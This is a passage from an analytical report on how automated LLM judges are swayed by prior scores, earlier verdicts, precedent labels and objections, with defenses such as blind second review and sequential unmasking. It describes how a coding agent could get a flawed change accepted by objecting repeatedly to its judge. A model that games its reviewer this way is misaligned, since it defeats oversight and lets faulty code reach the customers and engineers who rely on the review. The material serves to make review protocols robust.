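With 80% confidence and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, this gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The observer becomes less sure but keeps its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's revisions after opposing advice were on average 2.58 times as large as the ideal ones. A revision that large would lower 80% confidence to about 37%, so the model would switch its answer. Its revisions after agreeing advice were close to ideal, at 1.1 times the ideal size.

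The formula also implies that the observer should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence. Gemma switched far too readily, following opposing advice more than half the time unless its confidence was above the level in the right-hand column.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
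|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because advice that is right half the time carries no information about a two-way choice.

The two biases partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden, but only 9 points too high when it was visible. Hiding the first verdict from a judge like this may therefore make it more easily swayed by the next objection. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers. GPT-4o gave opposing advice too much weight as well, but the researchers could not check this for o1-preview because its probabilities were unavailable. All of these models were answering quiz questions, not judging another system's work, so the effects may differ in size for automated judges.

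### Earlier verdicts on other items

Teams often put many items into one conversation to avoid repeating the instructions. The judge's verdict on one code change may then influence its verdict on the next, even though the two changes are unrelated.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

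Part of this gap of 6.4 points is simple arithmetic. Once the judge has accepted a good proposal, the 29 others are slightly worse on average. But this can account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9. Li and Ding also fitted a model that allows for the quality of each proposal:

P(accept) = σ(θ + βY + γF + u), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the proposal's quality, Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, F is 1 for the first proposal in the batch, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. The estimate of β was negative for Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a version of the statistical model that went back three proposals fitted better.

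Shuffling the order and averaging the results is usually enough to find the best single item, but it can mislead when a team compares two groups. The curve σ is not a straight line, so two groups with the same average θ can have different acceptance rates if one group is more varied. A payment company can use the averaged results directly to estimate what share of an agent's changes its judge would accept, but it needs the fitted model to compare the underlying quality of two groups of changes.

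A larger study, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), appears to contradict this result. In it, 12 models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly divided. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a bias towards the earlier verdicts, with an extra tendency towards "no".

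The study's formula does not support that description. It defines the bias score as the change in the probability of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly negative or balanced histories and "yes" after mostly positive ones. The scores therefore translate as follows.

| Earlier verdicts | Published bias score | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" became about 11 points more likely |
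| Balanced | −0.101 | "Yes" became about 10 points more likely |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became about 5 points more likely |

The five-point figure is the average of these three scores, and it mixes changes in "yes" with changes in "no". Temkit's examples fit the formula better than the description. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments ten times out of ten when it saw them alone, but accepted all five every time after a mostly negative history. In a separate test on code, the probability of "yes" also rose after both kinds of one-sided history. If the formula is right, any history of verdicts made the judges more lenient, and a history of rejections did so most, which would agree with Li and Ding.

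Some of *AMEL*'s findings do not depend on the direction. A history changed a model's most common verdict in 15.3% of the combinations tested, and in 29% of those about code. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was initially unsure about. In a smaller test on code with two models, a history of factual questions had much less effect than a history of balanced verdicts, so conversation length was not the main cause.

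Code was the most affected subject in *AMEL* but the least affected in Kapetanovic et al.'s experiment. The wording of *AMEL*'s question may explain part of the difference. It asked whether code was "production-ready", a vague standard that probably leaves more room for context to influence the answer. When five people sorted the test items into clear and ambiguous cases, they agreed least about the code.

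### The verdict pulls and the content pushes

An earlier item leaves both its content and its verdict in the context. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request and three past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with a few details changed so that they clearly deserved either approval or denial. The researchers then attached decisions to these cases, sometimes the wrong ones.

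DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 55% of 65 such requests when it saw no past cases. With past cases, its approval rates were as follows.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Within each column, new verdicts moved towards the recorded decision, by 42 points on average. Within each row, the facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek approved fewer requests when the past cases were strong, perhaps because three hours of play looks worse beside three customers who stopped before two hours. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, with 33 points for the recorded decisions and 21 for the facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 also followed the recorded decisions, by 31 points on a set of invented policies, but the researchers did not test it for the effect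 of facts alone.

The facts shifted DeepSeek about as much on requests that human annotators thought deserved approval (25 points) as on those they would have denied (23 points), so the shift often moved it away from the human answer. This makes it less likely that the shift was a sensible correction, with strong past cases revealing what the request lacked.

The balance between the two effects depended on how similar the past cases were to the current request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the pull from the recorded decisions fell from 43 points to 9, while the push from the facts fell from 29 to 22. This could plausibly explain Li and Ding's result. Thirty different research proposals are not near-copies of one another, so the push should be stronger than the pull, and a proposal should be judged more harshly after a good one.

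In the most direct test of that explanation, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases itself before judging a borderline request in the same conversation. It approved the request 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the result is inconclusive because the interval runs from 27 points less often to 5 points more often. At the payment company, a judge that sees last month's decision on almost the same retry code will tend to copy it, while a judge that works through a queue of unrelated changes may be harsher on a change that follows a good one.

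### First impressions in AI peer review

Systems that assess scientific reviews read several comments on the same paper. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated how strongly the first reviewer's score influenced the final recommendation. The coefficient was 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees. This suggests that GPT-4o relied more on the first review than people did, though the committees' weighting is not necessarily right.

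Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, built a "meta-reviewer" that judges whether each criticism of a paper is correct, significant and supported by evidence. It works through all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. Some of a reviewer's comments on a paper about a silicon light source appeared to belong to a different paper. The meta-reviewer concluded that the reviewer had read the wrong paper. It then rejected later comments from that reviewer for the same reason, including ones about how silicon carries away heat, although experts rated those comments correct.

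In another case, three reviewers made similar complaints about replication. The meta-reviewer called all three significant, in nearly identical words, while the experts considered them only marginally significant. Kim and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the first assessment. The verdicts could equally come from a mistaken standard that the model would have applied to each complaint on its own. Kim and colleagues give examples but don't report how often this happens, and they did not have the same comments judged in separate conversations. The case of the supposed wrong paper is more convincing, because the error depends on a conclusion that the meta-reviewer drew from earlier comments.

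### When the output has changed too

After a judge returns the retry code, the agent usually revises and resubmits it. If the second score is higher, the code may be better, or the judge may be reacting to the discussion it can now see.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these possibilities. A model answered a question, read statements from six invented people and answered again. Judges then rated the same revised answer twice, once with the statements shown and once without them. Any difference between the two ratings has to come from the judge.

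The statements changed the answers considerably. On questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported a particular false claim. The average estimate was 14% when the model simply answered again, 33% after six people had endorsed the false claim, and 9% after six people had given the right answer.

They also changed the ratings of identical answers, but not in the same direction for every judge. Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed on these questions. Because the judges moved in opposite directions, averaging their ratings would have hidden most of the changes.

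The statements may have influenced the judges partly because the judges were unsure which answers were right. Across three question sets, the four open-weight judges gave correct answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.3. When they could see the correct answer, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. A judge that can check against a reference answer should have less need to rely on what other people in the conversation think, although Guerra and colleagues did not test whether a reference answer reduces the effect of the statements.

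### How far the results apply to current models

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The most recent evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, whose models include Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The main experiment on old scores used considerably older models as judges.

Newer or larger models are not reliably less affected. In *AMEL*, the effect on GPT-5.2 was half the size of that on GPT-4.1 Nano, but it differed very little among three Claude models of increasing size, up to Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, had the largest shift in score. Extended reasoning seems to help somewhat. On the invented policies, it reduced the effect of recorded decisions on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 55 points to 38. It also made the model stricter, reducing its approval rate when shown no past cases from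 54% to 25%.

Shao and colleagues' results on overlapping reports give some reason to expect better from the best current models, but their prompts supplied the relevant probabilities, which rarely accompany an old score in a pipeline. None of the studies of old scores and labels added real new evidence, such as a failed test, at the same time. The payment company's judge will often see an old "accept" together with fresh logs, and we can't predict from these experiments how much the "accept" would still influence the judge if the logs showed double charges.

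## What happens when the new context is an objection

When an automated judge returns the retry code, the coding agent can argue before revising anything, much as users can appeal a moderation decision. Unlike a test result, an objection comes from a party arguing for a particular verdict, and it may contain no new facts. Kumaran and colleagues found that models answering quiz questions gave too much weight to opposing advice, and automated judges have a similar weakness.

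### How often objections change a verdict

Researchers at Meta tested nine models for *Jagged Judges* (2026), including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether texts were safe, toxic or written by an AI, and whether answers to political questions were hedges or refusals. Each task had one version with two verdicts and another with a five-point scale, for 14 versions in total.

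After the first verdict, the researchers repeated the request, made a trivial change to it, or objected. The scripted objections expressed doubt, gave a counterargument, or claimed that other reviewers disagreed, and continued for up to ten turns. In a separate condition, another model wrote each objection after reading the judge's last reply.

| What followed the first verdict | Verdicts that changed |
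|---|---|
| Repetition or a trivial change | 2–9%, depending on the judge |
| Ten turns of the most effective scripted objection, two-way scale | 25–71%, depending on the task |
| Up to ten objections written by another model | 62–91%, depending on the task |

The second row shows the effect of sustained pressure, averaged over all nine judges. A single scripted objection changed 14% to 32% of two-way verdicts, depending on the kind of objection. In the third row, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, but a single persuading model changed about half.

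On the five-point scale, one scripted objection changed only 0.5% to 22% of verdicts. Part of the difference from two-way verdicts arises because the researchers didn't count one-point moves as changes. Timing also matters, because two-way verdicts mostly changed at the first objection or not at all, while five-point ratings drifted over several turns. After ten turns of the most effective scripted objection, the rates were 43.5% and 39.6%, respectively, so a finer scale may only delay the change.

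A judge that gives the same answer when asked again may still change it when challenged. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts when asked again, the lowest rate of any judge, but it changed 44% under sustained objections. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had the highest rate when asked again, at 9%, yet it kept more of its verdicts under objections than any other judge.

The researchers chose borderline items, which raised the rates of changed verdicts. When they repeated one safety task with an unfiltered sample, scripted objections changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% in the selected sample. Objections written by another model changed about 70% in both samples.

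The study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have stuck to their verdicts better. The nearest human figures come from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), which compared reviewers' scores before and after authors replied to them. At the 2025 conference, 75% of scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. These rates are not comparable with Meta's, because some replies contained new evidence and nobody knows which scores were right. But nearly all the scores that changed went up, which is what authors argue for.

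### Whether an objection steers the judge or unsettles it

An objection might move a judge towards a particular answer, or it might just make the judge doubt whatever it said first. Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to separate these two effects in *Stability vs. Manipulability*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. Only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When a challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed.

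This first test can't distinguish a judge that adopts whichever answer a challenge names from one that switches its verdict whenever it is questioned. There were only two answers, and the challenge always favoured the one the judge had rejected, so both kinds of judge would switch to the same answer.

In a second test, the researchers chose the named answer without regard to the first verdict, so about half the challenges supported what the judge had already said. After the challenges, 19.4% of verdicts reversed, but the share matching the named answer was 49.4%, compared with 51.3% after neutral reconsideration. This share should have risen if the challenges had steered the judges towards the named answer. If neutral reconsideration again left the original verdicts unchanged, roughly 9% of verdicts moved towards the named answer and 11% moved away from it.

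This shouldn't reassure the payment company much, because its coding agent objects only when the verdict is "return", and any reversal of that verdict is an "accept". The agent can therefore benefit just because the judge readily changes its verdict when challenged.

The results of the two tests are also somewhat inconsistent. If 49% of verdicts reverse when a challenge opposes them, opposing about half of them should reverse about 24% of the total, which is more than the 19.4% observed. The tests probably differed in something besides the choice of target. The 49% figure is good evidence that a judge can give repeatable verdicts and still reverse them when challenged, but it is a poor estimate of how often that happens, especially for newer models.

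### What the share of corrupting changes means

In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of verdict changes were corrupting when the objections were scripted, and 70% were when another model wrote the objections. The researchers suggest that the judges' tendency to agree outweighs accurate reassessment. These percentages alone can't establish that, because they depend on how many verdicts were right at the start.

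Suppose a judge gives 100 two-way verdicts and 80 are right. After objections, it abandons 16 of the right verdicts and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 26 changes, 16 are corrupting, or 62%, and accuracy falls to

80 − 16 + 10 = 74%

Yet the judge changed half of its wrong verdicts and only a fifth of its right ones, so it could tell them apart to some extent. It lost accuracy because it started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The same judge would produce very different results if it started with a different share of right verdicts.

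| Right at the start | Right verdicts abandoned (20%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (50%) | Corrupting share of changes | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 25 | 29% | 65 |
| 80 | 16 | 10 | 62% | 74 |
| 90 | 18 | 5 | 78% | 77 |

If a judge reversed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, the share of its reversals that changed a right verdict to a wrong one would equal its initial accuracy. Dutta and Moharir's first test came close to this. The judges had agreed with human preferences in 68% of cases, and they reversed 45% of those verdicts and 54% of the others. As a result, 64% of the reversals replaced a right verdict with a wrong one, slightly less than the 68% expected from indiscriminate flipping.

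Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive the break-even condition. With a for initial accuracy, and c and k for the shares of wrong and right verdicts that change, as before, reconsideration raises accuracy only if

c / k > a / (1 − a)

If a judge is 80% accurate, its revisions improve accuracy only if it is more than four times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. The judge in the example is only 2.5 times as likely. At 90% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed nine.

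To test whether models meet this condition, the researchers gave them yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle the answer. They then told the models, without giving reasons, that an assistant specialized in the field had given the opposite answer. Accuracy fell by 2 to 16 percentage points for all five models in the main experiment. Four newer models answered up to 250 questions each.

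| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89% | 28 | 6 | −8.8 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 90% | 16 | 4 | −4.8 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 90% | 9 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 3 | 4 | +0.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 avoided a loss mainly by changing almost nothing. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the specialist's objection seems to have added errors without adding corrections. A plain request to reconsider changed 22% of its wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, while the objection changed the same share of wrong answers and 13% of the right ones. The model had only 27 wrong answers, so the comparison is rough. *ReviewerToo* (2025) found that AI systems that review research papers also performed worse after rounds of rebuttal, possibly because they deferred too much.

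All the experiments on automated judges in this section challenged right and wrong verdicts alike. Real appeals could do better if people mostly contest wrong verdicts. If only half of the contested verdicts were right, the judge in the example would gain 15 points on them. An agent that contests every rejection does not single out the wrong ones in this way.

### When to reopen a verdict

A company could refuse all objections, but then the agent could never point out a file that the judge had missed. A more sensible rule reopens a verdict only for a fact or an argument that somebody can check. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which simulates a court with language models, has a formal version. An objection o to a judgment J is valid only if

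Diff(o, J) > τ and Sup(o, T) > τ

Diff measures how far the objection departs from the judgment, Sup measures how strongly the case text T supports the objection, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. An objection that merely insists the judgment is wrong fails the second condition. The rule is too narrow for code review, though, because T contains only the original case, and a valid objection may rest on something new, such as the bank's documentation.

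The payment company could sort objections to a "return" verdict like this.

| The objection | What to do |
|---|---|
| Another file already prevents duplicate charges | Open the file and run the code; reopen if it is true |
| The bank ignores a second request with the same payment number | Check the documentation and test it; reopen if it is true |
| The judge misread the retry loop | Have another judge trace the loop without reading the agent's argument |
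| The standard is too strict | Refer it to whoever sets the standard; the verdict stands meanwhile |
| The code is correct and the judge should reconsider | Record it; the verdict stands |

The last row needs an exception. If an experienced payments engineer seldom objects and is usually right, her saying "this looks wrong" is evidence even without a reason. Somebody should check the verdict again, but not reverse it automatically.

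Evidence from a real appeals process supports tying reversals to checks. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studied sellers on a large e-commerce platform who had lost their first appeal against restrictions. When second reviewers overturned a rejection, it was often because they had done something the first reviewer had not, such as verifying an invoice. In an offline test, a language model that only read the case agreed with the second reviewers 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model had to ground each reason in a verification step and could request more information. The test probably included only about 25 appeals, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A fuller system that also used structured records of past cases later agreed with the human reviewers in 132 of 136 live appeals.

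The check should happen outside the conversation where the objection arose. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and selected cases where another model disagreed. They showed each model the other's full reasoning, either as a user's follow-up or next to its own answer in a new comparison. On average, the models adopted the other answer 56.1% of the time after a follow-up and 43.6% in the comparison. In the comparison, they corrected fewer of their wrong answers (56%, against 66%) but also abandoned fewer of their right ones (31%, against 45%).

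About half of the original answers in that study were right, so both formats raised accuracy. If the same rates applied to a judge that was right 80% of the time, accuracy would fall to 57% after follow-ups and 66% after side-by-side comparisons. A fresh side-by-side comparison is therefore better than a follow-up, but it doesn't replace checking the disputed claim.

A cautious instruction doesn't reliably protect correct answers either. Tang and Lin told three older models to change an answer only if the passage supported the change. Changes from right to wrong fell from 171 to 76, and changes from wrong to right rose from 39 to 45, so the models still lost more correct answers than they gained. When the objection came with an argument, the instruction made no significant difference to the four newer models.

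*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) recommends checking repairs with a tool outside the loop between the judge and the system that responds to it. For the retry code, that could be a test in which a simulated bank takes the money and never replies. If the agent is right that duplicates are impossible, the test will show only one charge.

Once somebody has verified a fact, the next judge should see it together with the original code, because a summary of the dispute can easily omit the line that decides it. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from pairs of answers and then choose between the answers using only that evidence. Their agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when they recorded the evidence and chose in a single step, with the answers in view.

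The company should also refuse to consider the same objection twice. Suppose a judge changes 5% of its verdicts for no reason whenever it reconsiders. Over ten independent reconsiderations, the chance of at least one change is about 40%, which benefits an agent that can keep objecting until it gets an "accept". The company should apply the same admission rule to objections against an "accept", whether they come from engineers or from customers who have paid twice, because appeals against rejections alone can only make the review more lenient.

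### Which verdicts are likely to move

In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of whether verdicts would change after an objection was how far the nine judges had agreed at the outset. The size of the initial majority on an item correlated with how often judges later changed their verdicts on it, with an average strength of 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weaker for a single judge's consistency, at 0.42 when the judge repeated the same judgment and 0.37 when two arguments swapped places. Larger majorities went with fewer changes in all 84 combinations of task and type of objection.

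Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with only two judges. The reversal rate was 43% for the 83 pairs of answers on which the judges had initially agreed and 75% for the 17 on which they had disagreed. The judges' confidence did not help identify the verdicts they would later reverse, since they reported at least 70 out of 100 for every verdict.

Items that judges disagree on are probably hard to judge, and people find some of them hard too. On one safety task, the most effective kind of scripted objection changed 37% of verdicts where human annotators had been split and 27% where they had been unanimous. Neither study tested whether sending contested items to other judges produces better verdicts, but doing so is a reasonable use of limited attention. If the payment company's judges split over the retry code before the agent objects, the case should go to judges who have not read the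 objection, or to a payments engineer, and the first judge shouldn't settle it by arguing with the agent.

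## Deciding what the second reviewer sees

A second reviewer needs the facts that the first reviewer found, but can usually do without the verdict. The facts and the verdict tend to appear together in a comment thread or a model's conversation history, so the payment company has to separate them.

### Four arrangements

| Second judge | Cost | Information lost | Protection from the first verdict |
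|---|---|---|---|
| The same judge, with its history | Lowest | None | None |
| The same judge in a new context | A second full reading | Whatever the first review found but nobody wrote down | Hides the verdict, but the judge may repeat its own mistakes |
| A different judge who does not see the verdict | A full reading by someone who may not know the code | The same, plus the first judge's experience | The strongest, except against errors both judges share |
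| A judge who records a view and then sees the verdict | A full reading and a second decision | None in the end | Full for the recorded view, partial for the final one |

Reusing the same judge with its history is good enough for bookkeeping, such as removing a withdrawn test result from an estimate, but it is a poor way to find mistakes. Without outside advice, the main model in Kumaran and colleagues' study never changed a first answer that it could see. Prompts telling a judge to ignore old scores have not worked reliably.

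Opening a new context is easy with a language model, but it gives the model no new knowledge. If the model does not consider that a bank can take a payment and its reply can still get lost, it will probably miss the fault in both reviews. A different judge may know about lost replies, but she won't know what the first judge learned. The company should give her the facts found so far and their sources, but not the first verdict.

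A second reviewer who records her own view first can still see everything afterwards, and the company gets two views to compare. But she may then defend the view she recorded. For example, doctors who made a diagnosis before consulting an AI system gained less from its advice than they could have.

For routine changes, a new context with the list of facts is probably the best value. For code that moves money, a different judge is easily worth the extra cost, and she should record her own verdict before seeing the first one.

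### Experts who reversed their own conclusions

Forensic laboratories face the same choice when a second examiner verifies the work of a first. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI fingerprint examiners said they were "100%" certain that a print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was not his. The examiners who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it, according to *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022).

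Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague gave each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. The pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

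Only one of the five experts called the prints a match again. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. The experts had agreed months earlier to be tested without notice, so they believed they were doing ordinary work.

Some of these reversals could have happened without the false story. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached different conclusions 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least four reversals among five experts is about 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain them. However, nobody re-examined these pairs without the story, and the usual reversal rate for these prints may have been higher than 10%.

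The story was also much stronger than a colleague's "accept", because it presented the match as a proven mistake. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary code review. But most of the experts apparently could not ignore the background, even though they were told to ignore it and look only at the prints.

*Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues, 2020) compared blind and non-blind review in ordinary casework. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high in blind review. If non-blind reviewers disagreed in 10% of cases, for instance, blind reviewers would disagree in about 36%. Some of the additional disagreements may be new mistakes, so the figure does not measure how many errors blind review catches, but it suggests that a non-blind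 reviewer's agreement is weak confirmation of the first examiner's conclusion.

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a 2024 Oregon ruling that barred prosecutors from telling the court that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner knew those conclusions before starting work.

A machine's score can have a similar influence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared photographs with the face of an unknown criminal. They judged a face as more similar when told that the software had scored it as a closer match, although the scores were random. The payment company should therefore hide an automated judge's score and stated confidence as well as its verdict.

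### Sequential unmasking

In sequential unmasking, a reviewer receives information in a fixed order and records a judgement before each new piece. In fingerprint work, the examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. Otherwise she may find features in a smudged crime-scene print because she has just seen them in the suspect's clear one.

The original version let examiners revise their description freely afterwards, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documentation makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. In their "linear" version, examiners also record how confident they are in each part of the description. An examiner can easily justify revising a part she had marked as uncertain. If she wants to revise one she had marked as certain, a second examiner might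 check it blind, or the laboratory might forbid the change. Dror and his colleagues also suggest capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to a description but not delete from it.

These limits apply to the description of the evidence, not to the final conclusion, and a software team that copies them should keep that distinction. If a reviewer writes "nothing here checks whether the bank has already charged the customer" and deletes the sentence after learning that a colleague accepted the code, somebody should look into it. But the method is working as intended when she changes "accept" to "return" because the logs show double charges.

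Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the approach beyond comparisons of prints and other patterns. The expanded method first removes information that is irrelevant to the task and starts with the evidence itself. It then orders the rest by three criteria:

- **biasing power:** how strongly the information pushes a reviewer towards one conclusion
- **objectivity:** how little its meaning depends on who is reading it
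- **relevance:** how essential it is to the task

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. Low ratings are better, so higher ratings mean more subjectivity or irrelevance. They suggest the following ratings, based on published experiments.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
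| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Database software's ranking of possible matches | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The ranking is useful but biases the examiner, so the recommendation is to show it to her later rather than withhold it. A colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and the examiner compares them before seeing the ranking. If the ranking then changes her mind, she has to explain why.

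The criteria can conflict. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review an alleged child victim's interview. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Another 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Supporters of the recording called it the most accurate evidence, but others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. The payment company will face similar disagreements, so it should set the order of the evidence before anyone knows what it contains.

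Evidence that the order of information itself reduces bias is mixed. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss their experiment, in which 308 lay people used a scoring tool to help assess a fictitious offender's risk of reoffending. Irrelevant details about the case biased the final assessments by the same amount whether participants saw them before or after using the tool.

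Two supporters of sequential unmasking replied that the method excludes irrelevant details rather than delaying them. They also pointed out that participants had learned the correct score after using the tool. This is a serious limitation, because the feedback could have erased any scoring errors that the early details caused, and with them any benefit of the delay. Even so, starting from a correct score did not protect people from irrelevant details that came later. The company should therefore leave such details out and use the sequence for information the reviewer needs.

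### A protocol for the payment change

A coordinator, either a person or a short program, prepares the file for the second reviewer and removes the first reviewer's name, the number of earlier attempts, the agent's stated confidence and any note about a deadline. The reviewer then works through five steps. She cannot edit an earlier entry, but she can add a correction.

| Step | The coordinator releases | The reviewer records |
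|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request, the new code and the files it uses | What the code does after a timeout, the chance of a fault, her confidence and any missing evidence |
| 2 | The full test results and what each test covers | The new chance of a fault and the result that changed it |
| 3 | The week's logs, including the number of retries | The same, for the logs |
| 4 | The agent's explanation and colleagues' factual findings, without their verdicts | Which claims she checked and what she found |
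| 5 | The earlier verdicts and their reasons | Her verdict and the reason for any change since step 4 |

At step 1, she might put the chance of a fault at 30% because the code retries after every timeout without checking with the bank whether the first payment went through. The passing tests lower her estimate only to 25%, because none of them covers a lost reply. The logs then show double charges, so the two earlier acceptances at step 5 no longer matter.

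The protocol matters more if the logs contain too few retries to settle the question. Suppose the second reviewer's estimate is still 25% when she learns that a colleague accepted the change twice, and it then drops to 5%. If she can name a fact she missed, such as a duplicate check at the bank, the drop may be justified. If she can't, the coordinator should send the code to a third reviewer who has seen neither opinion.

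The logs are more objective than anyone's reading of the code, which is a reason to show them to the second reviewer first. But seeing the logs first risks hindsight bias, whereas reading the code first shows what a careful reviewer could have spotted before release. If the only decision is whether to switch the change off today, the logs should come first, because one confirmed double charge is enough reason to switch it off.

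Recording an estimate at every step can also give the latest evidence too much weight, as it did in Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial. The reviewer should therefore reread the evidence as a whole before giving her verdict. An automated judge can avoid carrying over its earlier estimates by starting each step in a new context that contains all the evidence released so far but none of its own verdicts.

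### Fixing the evidence before scoring

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a related method, which they call "proof before preference", for automated judges. To compare two summaries, the judge must first write notes on their accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only the notes. The total scores decide the winner.

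The researchers asked five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) to judge pairs of summaries, each labeled as written by a language model or by older software. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. After the judge gave a verdict, the researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

| Method | Verdicts that changed after the swap | Pairs called a tie with no labels |
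|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 76–85% | Almost none |
| Reasoning through the four criteria | 76–82% | 71–84% |
| Proof before preference | 5–22% | 82–94% |

Reasoning through the criteria helped the judges recognise equal summaries but barely affected how often they changed their verdicts after the swap. It also made them more vulnerable to padding. Adding redundant text to one summary shifted verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and at most 2 for proof before preference.

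The experiment's main weakness is that the new information was always worthless. A judge that can score only from locked notes will resist a misleading label, but it may resist a valid correction just as much. Tapwal and colleagues did not test this, and they report no confidence intervals. The prompt also displayed the labels while the judge was writing its notes, so locking the notes did not keep the labels out of the evidence.

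Locking can also lose information, as Singh's experiments suggested. For code review, the company could lock the notes against deletion, keep the code visible during scoring, and let the judge add a dated note when a new fact arrives.

### Combining two verdicts

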